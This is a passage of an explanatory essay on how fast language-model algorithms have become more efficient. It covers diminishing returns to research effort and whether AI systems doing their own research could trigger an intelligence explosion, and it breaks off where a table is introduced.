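Ablations also miss any changes the experimenters don't test. Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, tokenisers (which split text into the units a model reads), or mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each word). Adding rough estimates for these from other studies raises the total to about 76-fold, but 22,000-fold is still about 290 times larger.

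### Gains that grow with computation

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing progress by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can compare each word directly with earlier ones. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach the better loss of 4.4.

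The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. The loss above an estimated floor of 1.9, which no model can get below, falls in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for the Transformer and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM, where *C* is training computation. When the Transformer's computation grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold (10 to the power 0.093/0.067) to match its loss, so the gap in computation widens about 2.4-fold each time. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later refinements hardly changed how well Transformers scale.

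Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent improvement, a better way to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. With 100 times the computation, their formula makes the model 29 times larger and the text 3.5 times longer. In 2022 the team that built the Chinchilla model showed that both should grow about tenfold. The older advice did little harm in small training runs but wasted much more computation in large ones. By 2023 the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient, assuming that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, which is unknown for many models.

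Extended to typical 2023 training budgets, the results multiply as follows.

| Source of gain | Size at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of the budget | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else included in the total | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, measured in logarithms, to the two scale-dependent changes, which account for 10.4 of its 11.7 doublings. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold figure is 6.5 times as large. For a developer using only 10^16 arithmetic operations, progress might have been as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give hardware over ten years.

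A growth rate for algorithmic efficiency means little unless its baseline algorithm is known. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same type of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency rises 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero.

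The estimate's weak point is its extrapolation from small models. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020. The LSTM results cover compute budgets up to about 10^17 operations, and the 2023 estimate depends on the trend continuing for another five powers of ten. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curve still matches the experiments at 10^16 operations. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold. The LSTMs may also be at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

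The evidence that Transformers gain on LSTMs as computation grows is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap in 2023. The two scale-dependent changes also account for most of the logarithmic gain in all of those sensitivity tests. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers may have found methods that suit large computing budgets because their budgets were growing. With a fixed amount of computation, they might have looked for different kinds of improvements, so these results don't show that the best algorithms must always need large budgets.

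### Optimisers whose advantage may shrink

Some innovations seem to become less useful as models grow. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW, long the standard choice, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat the parameters in a layer as a grid and adjust them together. Several papers have claimed that new optimisers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

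*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared the optimizer AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each one separately. Much of the alternatives' claimed advantage disappeared. Correcting a single poor setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training almost twice as fast. The best alternatives were still about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Extending the trend, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon, one of the alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

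However, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a steady advantage of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers used theory to work out how settings such as the size of each adjustment should change as models grow. With the wrong scaling rules, the advantage quickly vanished. They also noted that small errors matter because loss falls so slowly with computation that a 2 per cent difference in loss can mean a 40 per cent difference in estimated computation.

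Larger tests don't support a general decline either. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion and 8 billion are used for each word. Muon's advantage grew when the models processed more text between adjustments. This counts against assuming that the advantage must disappear, but it doesn't directly refute Wen and colleagues' prediction, which was for ordinary models.

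Whether Muon or AdamW does better also depends on what one measures. In the small language models of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon did better for the same amount of training text, but AdamW did better for the same training time because Muon's calculations were slow. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models after fine-tuning, a further round of training for particular uses. AdamW did better when there was enough initial training text, and larger models needed less text per parameter to reach that point. An optimiser that saves computation in initial training may therefore produce a worse model after fine-tuning.

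### Why the published rates differ

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from under twofold to 60-fold a year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* looked at a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with fixed training data and target loss and little variation in model size. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025.

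The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws lines through the models that used the least training computation so far to reach each level of a combined benchmark score.

| Source | What counts as progress | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
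| Patel and Han | Better methods and text, at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | Better methods at fixed data and model size, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Advantage over an LSTM as budgets grow, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Less computation for the same loss, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Epoch AI's review | Its writer's best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
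| MIRI | Less computation to match an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

MIRI's range comes from two ways of summarising the same lines. The median slope gives 16-fold, and an average using the author's own weights gives about 60-fold. He forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

MIRI measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model falls. Developers who are catching up have an advantage over pioneers because they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the performance of its larger teacher with about 3 per cent of the training computation. The usual accounting excludes the computation used to train the teacher, so rapid catch-up progress doesn't mean that the best models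 are becoming more efficient at the same rate.

Unlike Ho and colleagues, MIRI also included some gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Epoch AI's review estimates that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times more training computation. Part of any gain in benchmark scores may also come from training aimed at the benchmarks.

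The guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's review is its writer's own, not the organisation's position. He does not claim much precision and says the guess might change from day to day. That rate is hard to explain by algorithms alone, because it would imply a million-fold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range of two- to sixfold, taken from a 2024 study.

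The falling price of using a finished model is another measure of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in *Price of Progress* that algorithms make models about three times cheaper to run each year at the same quality, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that this figure agrees with the training estimate by Ho and colleagues only by coincidence. He attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which transfers improvements from ever larger models to small ones, and explains the training estimate by a separate process, the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs.

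Byrnes also gives an example of how a large fall in training cost could include only a modest gain from learning algorithms. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by early 2026 a program called nanochat could train a model to match it for $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models.

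### Progress from better data

Most of these estimates include gains from better training text, which are not algorithmic in the sense defined earlier. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the label "algorithmic progress" is therefore misleading. Developers once trained models on lightly filtered web pages. They now select text carefully, pay experts to write more, and use AI systems to generate examples of the tasks they care about.

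The experiment by Patel and Han is the most direct test. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better text gave a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and better training methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in computation, though, the gains overlap considerably. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined changes to Transformers.

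The comparison probably understates what better methods contribute at large scale. Patel and Han point out that many of these methods prevent large training runs from failing or running out of memory, which a small experiment cannot measure. Carefully selecting text may also matter less for large models, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too, and because strict filtering leaves so little text that developers must repeat it many times. The benchmark consisted mostly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and other tests might favour different text.

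Gundlach is more sceptical about data quality. GPT-2's developers trained it on the same text repeatedly, whereas later developers who matched its performance used more varied text, mostly only once. Much of the apparent gain from better text may therefore come from knowing how much text to use and how often to repeat it. He guesses that better quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, gave a two- to fourfold gain. Adding the gains from both better quality and better use of data to the contest results would raise his estimate from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold a year.

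Epoch AI's review suggests that both data and scale dependence are important. It notes that models improved over the year before the review without much growth in training computation, which is easy to explain by better data but hard to explain by scale dependence. But gains from filtering web text are limited, because most of the text collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed archive only so much by filtering it. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-generated text can replace the archive.

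### Whether the growth rate is falling

None of these studies shows convincingly that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is falling. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant rate, so their main estimate cannot reveal a slowdown. The rates in the table, about threefold before 2023 and at least 16-fold afterwards, can't be treated as a single accelerating series because the later figure counts distillation and post-training.

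Gundlach's figures give the best hint of a slowdown. At about 10^18 operations, his team's experiments imply a 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year. The gain after 2019 was only 2.85-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. However, the contest results imply a 6.77-fold gain over the same four years, so the experiments probably left out some later innovations. The earlier period also includes the switch to Transformers, and one large jump followed by smaller gains is weak evidence of a lasting decline. Progress in the contest has sped up recently, although Gundlach expects it to reach a limit eventually.

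Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes algorithmic progress has sped up. In 2025 he cited his former team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year and guessed that the current rate was about fourfold. Byrnes suspects that some of the increase is double counting. When a company adds chips, they may at first work less efficiently together. If engineers then restore the old efficiency, an estimate that counts their work as algorithmic progress and also counts all the new chips as extra computation includes the same gain twice.

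Measured progress could still slow even if researchers keep finding new ideas as quickly as before. If much of that progress comes from running scale-dependent methods on ever larger compute budgets, it will slow when those budgets stop growing. AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips would face the same constraint, although Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale dependence could count for or against a rapid acceleration, depending on the other assumptions.

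## How much research effort each further gain costs

To measure how fast returns are diminishing, researchers have to compare growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. In AI, effort has grown very quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year.

### The Jones model

Most researchers who make this comparison use a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Applied to algorithms, it is:

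rate of improvement = θ × *E*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is current algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of improvement is the amount *A* rises in a year.
- *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any given moment. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they achieve less than that, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.
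- β (beta) measures how quickly proportional gains get harder as efficiency rises. If it is zero, a team of fixed size achieves the same percentage gain every year. If it is above zero, returns are diminishing.
- θ (theta) is a constant that converts effort into progress.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 as a conservative value for research in general. At this value, a field that increased its effort 100-fold for a year would progress only about 30 times as fast.

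If λ and β are both 1, the exponent of *A* is zero, so the formula reduces to θ × *E*, and a constant research effort adds the same amount of efficiency every year. If efficiency starts at 1 and rises by 1 a year, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three years and 8 after seven. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so efficiency keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero.

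Now suppose effort doubles every year. Researchers add 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, so efficiency goes from 1 to 2, then to 4, then to 8. Efficiency again grows at a steady exponential rate for as long as effort keeps doubling, even though each doubling of efficiency still takes twice as much work as the last.

With other values of λ and β, efficiency may grow faster or slower than effort. Dividing the rate of improvement by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ × *E*^λ / *A*^β. This growth rate can stay constant only if *E*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is therefore the long-run percentage rise in efficiency for each one per cent rise in effort, called the *return to research effort*, or *r*.

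If *r* is 0.5, efficiency grows half as fast as effort, and to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, a field must quadruple its effort each time efficiency doubles. If *r* is 2, it needs only 41 per cent more effort for each doubling. Returns diminish in both cases because β is above zero. An *r* of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in the simplest models of AI systems that do all the research themselves, but it does not determine whether returns diminish.

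### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that returns to research diminish. It found that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density grew by about 35 per cent a year throughout, so a chart of density alone would not show that each gain was taking more research effort.

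In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The result depends on how they counted the spending. The increase was only eightfold when they weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. It was 352-fold when they counted only Intel and AMD, but Intel accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the growth of a small company.

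Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by the number of researchers. They assume λ is 1, which lets them calculate β from how fast productivity falls as the technology improves. The crop figures are ranges because they used two measures of the relevant research.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
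| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chips have a much lower β because their density rose so much. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. Companies wanted better chips so much that they kept expanding research, which drove its productivity down. With a β of 0.2 and a λ of 1, *r* for chips is about 5.

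Research productivity sometimes rises. In cancer research, the number of years of life saved per published paper rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. In a sample of companies listed on the US stock market, research productivity fell at more than 85 per cent of them but rose at some.

None of these case studies concerns software. Bloom and colleagues give a good reason not to infer constant returns from steady progress in algorithms, but they don't provide a value of *r* for algorithms. Chips, corn and cotton differ too much for anyone to borrow a value from another field.

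### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated *r* for five kinds of software. Their best data come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers have published their test results since 2013. To measure efficiency, Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of playing strength, counting a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling. To measure effort, they used the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

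The estimates for Stockfish are a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which give an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. A 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 1.1. At the central estimate, Stockfish's developers must increase their testing about 2.3-fold with each doubling of efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

Both measures have weaknesses. Using a fixed 99 points per doubling is a simplification, because the value of a doubling depends on the hardware. Fishtest records how many experiments developers ran, which partly measures computing power. It does not record how many people worked on the engine or how long they spent thinking.

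For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of people who had published papers on the subject. The table shows their results and, based on each median, how much effort must increase for each further doubling to keep the same pace.

| Field and period | Efficiency doubled every | Median *r* | 90% interval | Extra effort per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
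| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 55% |
| SAT solving, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 22% |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 90% |

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the measure is the number of trials a program needs, which can fall even if the program uses as much computation as before.

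A field can progress quickly and still get a low return on research effort. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving, but the figures imply that the number of authors working on vision almost doubled every year, while the number working on SAT grew by 8 or 9 per cent a year. Vision therefore improved less for each proportional increase in effort.

Even the bottom of the SAT estimate's interval is above 1, which makes it look like the strongest evidence of high returns in software, but Erdil and colleagues inferred its rate of progress indirectly. They combined the conclusion by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Fichte and colleagues based their conclusion on counts of solved problems, which are hard to convert into a yearly gain in efficiency.

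The linear programming estimate depends heavily on the period. Efficiency doubled only about three times in those 20 years, whereas on Bixby's test problem it doubled about once a year between 1988 and 2003. An estimate from the earlier period would probably be several times higher, unless the number of researchers also grew much faster then.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The Jones formula has three unknown constants, λ, β and θ. Progress also varies by chance, so a researcher needs at least four data points to estimate all the unknowns. Outside chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one data point per field. They therefore started with a very wide range of plausible values, including a 90 per cent interval for *r* from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the single data point to narrow it. The results depend partly on these starting assumptions. They also warn that the resulting intervals understate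 the uncertainty, because they could not check whether the model fits with one data point per field.

More data may not help much to separate λ from β if effort and efficiency rise together. Erdil and colleagues had 67 years of figures for the US economy from Bloom and colleagues, but the two series had a correlation of 0.974, which left the equivalent of about three years of data for separating λ from β. The ratio *r* is easier to estimate because different pairs of λ and β can give the same ratio.

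A common shortcut for estimating *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this gives 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model. The shortcut is most reliable once efficiency and effort are both growing steadily. In the first example, efficiency keeps rising while effort stays constant, so the shortcut would give an infinite return, although the true *r* is 1.

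Estimates for current AI mostly rely on this shortcut, so they depend on how fast efficiency is growing, which is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, 2.5-fold for the largest, and threefold according to Ho and colleagues. If research staff grow 2.3-fold a year, as at OpenAI, these rates imply an *r* of about 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 respectively (using logarithms of the yearly factors). Using the rate for the largest training runs instead of the rate for small ones is enough to move the estimate from well below 1 to slightly above it.

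Counting only staff also leaves out the computation that researchers use for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a correction in which effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much developers spend on each. Suppose developers spend half their money on staff, who increase 2.3-fold a year, and half on experimental computation, which increases fourfold (the even split and the fourfold figure are invented). Effort then grows about threefold a year. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, *r* falls from 1.1 to about 0.8.

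*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that existing estimates of the return to research effort are probably too high. They come from a period when computation grew rapidly, so larger computers may have produced or made possible some of the gains credited to researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues, also advises caution because software depends on hardware, so the measured return might fall once computing power stopped growing.

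Ideas borrowed from other fields can cause the same error. A researcher who makes image recognition more efficient may be using a method that someone else invented for translation, but the vision data include only the vision researcher's work. If the outside work grows faster than the field's own research, the estimate of *r* will be too high. The estimate can also be too low. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from almost nothing. If progress depended on the broader group, the narrow count would exaggerate the growth in effort.

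Effort may respond to progress as well as cause it. Researchers may move into a field because it is doing well, or because it has stalled and needs more people. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this, even with the Stockfish data. Epoch AI still gives the chess estimate the most weight, because it is the only one with frequent measurements. It treats the other estimates as a sign that an *r* above 1 is plausible in software, which seems about right.

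### Whether ideas are really harder to find

Research productivity can fall for reasons other than good ideas running out. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts the data of Bloom and colleagues but disputes their explanation. More researchers may duplicate each other's work or compete for the same grants, and regulation or culture may prevent people from using good ideas. The essay objects that Bloom and colleagues assume these other influences are constant and then attribute the whole decline to β.

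The objection is correct about the size of β. The published version of their paper gives a β of 3.1 for the US economy, assuming that λ is 1. A λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.55 would give the same *r* of about 0.32 and fit steady growth equally well. The difference matters in practice because better coordination might reduce duplication but cannot make undiscovered ideas easier to find.

Duplication of this kind is much less convincing as the whole explanation. If β were zero, any contribution from extra researchers would have raised the growth rate as effort grew. For growth to stay constant, λ would also have to be zero, meaning that an 18-fold increase in chip research added nothing. Bloom and colleagues similarly reply that when they set λ to 0.75, research productivity for chips still falls by 5.1 per cent a year, compared with 6.8 per cent before. They add that their measure of effort already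 allows for one source of waste, because less talented researchers usually earn less and so count for less.

The statistical evidence for the whole economy is weaker than this reply suggests. Using the US data, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero (*p* = 0.13), which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity growth. They argue that spending on "intellectual property", which includes films and music, may be a poor measure of the work that makes an economy more productive. For Stockfish they could reject a λ of zero (*p* = 0.004), which is at least some evidence that more effort brings faster progress in software.

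Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a different challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by counting ideas directly. They tracked the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had increased on average. Output per worker also continued to grow faster at firms whose patents grew faster. The part of firms' growth that patents did not explain declined.

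Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay based on an earlier version of that study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50 per cent after 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure of an increase. The number of "breakthrough" patents per research dollar tripled. The text of these patents differs from that of earlier ones but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. The essay attributes slower growth to markets, because more productive firms no longer take customers from less productive ones as readily.

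Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas. Erdil and colleagues note that changes in the law can alter how many patents firms file without any change in the underlying research. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If inventors produced as many patents per dollar as before but each patent improved the technology by a smaller percentage, returns would still be diminishing in the sense that matters for algorithmic efficiency.

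The market explanation is also less relevant to algorithms than to the economy as a whole. A new seed raises average crop yields only if farmers plant it, but researchers can measure a faster solver's full gain on a test computer even if nobody buys it. Weak competition might lead companies to invest less in solvers, or to spend more on protecting their position than on improving the product. Bloom and colleagues concede that such "defensive" research, or a decline in basic research, could explain part of the fall in productivity they measured.

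*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* takes a middle position, arguing that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, so growth depends on the balance between the two. The essay treats the slowdown of the past 50 years as unusual in a much longer history of acceleration.

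## When AI systems do the research themselves

If AI systems can do research, the amount of research no longer depends only on hiring people. Better algorithms can increase the effort that goes into finding the next ones. I. J. Good built his 1965 argument on this possibility. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

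Good's premises imply that each machine can improve on the last, but they don't imply that the improvements stay large or come quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 20 per cent better, the successor designs one that is a further 10 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is more than about 46 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires the machines' growing ability as researchers to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

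### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may reach human intelligence but doubts that growth would accelerate for long afterwards. He points to extreme predictions such as a model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would be infinite by 2026.

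Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, and in the 2000s they approved less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He also cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research that Bloom and colleagues measured, and expects AI research to follow the same pattern.

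Returns diminish in these examples, but an explosion is still possible if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. The figures for chips imply a return to research effort, *r*, of about 5, so progress would have accelerated if every doubling of density had also doubled research effort. Drugs and crops look much less promising. The outcome for AI depends on the value of *r* for algorithms and on how much research better AI systems can do.

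Thorstad offers diminishing returns as one of five reasons for putting the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, not as proof that one is impossible. His argument is strongest against the prediction he set out to criticise, that machine intelligence will keep growing until it exceeds ours by about as much as ours exceeds that of mice. It is weaker against the prediction that AI progress will speed up for a few years and then slow down. Even a temporary speed-up could have large effects.

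### Diminishing returns with and without an explosion

A simple model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows both outcomes. In the model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each writes one paper a month. When they have written enough papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The table continues Eth and Davidson's two examples to a fourth doubling.

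| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | Time | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.75 | 0.8 months |

Research gets harder in both examples. The number of researchers doubles each time efficiency does, so progress slows if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, and accelerates if it needs fewer than twice as many. An *r* of 1 means it needs exactly twice as many. In the accelerating example, the doubling times add up to eight months, after which efficiency would be infinite. Eth and Davidson don't expect this to happen, because physical limits must eventually bring *r* down to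 zero.

Progress can be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about 30-fold in ten months.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

At present AI systems do only part of the research, so doubling their efficiency does not double the total effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors published in September 2026, gives a condition that also covers partial automation. It combines *r* with two other elasticities: *s*, the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1 per cent, and *c*, the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

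In the Jones model, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β, where *E* is research effort and *A* is efficiency. If human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant, the condition follows in four steps.

1. Efficiency rises by 1 per cent, so capability rises by *c* per cent.
2. The more capable AI systems raise research effort by *s* × *c* per cent.
3. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ × *s* × *c* per cent, while the greater difficulty of further research lowers it by β per cent.
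4. The growth rate therefore rises if λ × *s* × *c* is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β, and writing *r* for λ/β, gives *r* × *s* × *c* > 1.

Once outside inputs stop growing, AI progress keeps speeding up if *r* × *s* × *c* stays above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's simple model, doubling efficiency doubles effort, so *s* × *c* equals 1 and the condition for continued acceleration is *r* > 1.

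Feedback that is too weak to meet the condition can still make AI progress much faster. If the product is 0.5, an outside input that raises efficiency by 1 per cent leads to a further rise of 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2 per cent. AI assistance would therefore double the long-run growth rate for as long as staff and computation kept growing.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a similar threshold. His model uses the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. When this ratio is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next. The model also includes the time it takes to turn an improvement into a better AI researcher. If the ratio is 2 and each generation takes six months to develop, the effect of a small improvement cannot double more often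 than every six months, however much research the AI systems do.

### Testing the condition with current data

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. They define capability so that each additional point multiplies it by about 2.7. This scale is arbitrary, but it cancels out of the product *s* × *c*. They then put two estimates into the condition.

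- They set *r* at 1, because efficiency, research staff and experimental computation have each grown about threefold a year.
- They set *c* at 6.5, based on Epoch AI's data on how the index rises with training computation. Each doubling of computation goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

The condition becomes 1 × *s* × 6.5 > 1, so *s* must be above about 0.15, meaning that one more point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, replacing the older model with the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

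To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI did not make engineers measurably more productive in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, which puts *r* × *s* × *c* at a little under 0.6. Doubling efficiency would therefore raise research effort by roughly 50 per cent instead of the 100 per cent needed.

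The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The staff estimated it themselves, and the figure comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Faster engineering also raises total research effort by less than it raises engineers' output, because research needs computation as well as labour.

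But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the last eight points had brought all the gain, the recent effect would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably rising.

The threshold is also very sensitive to the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still tripling each year.

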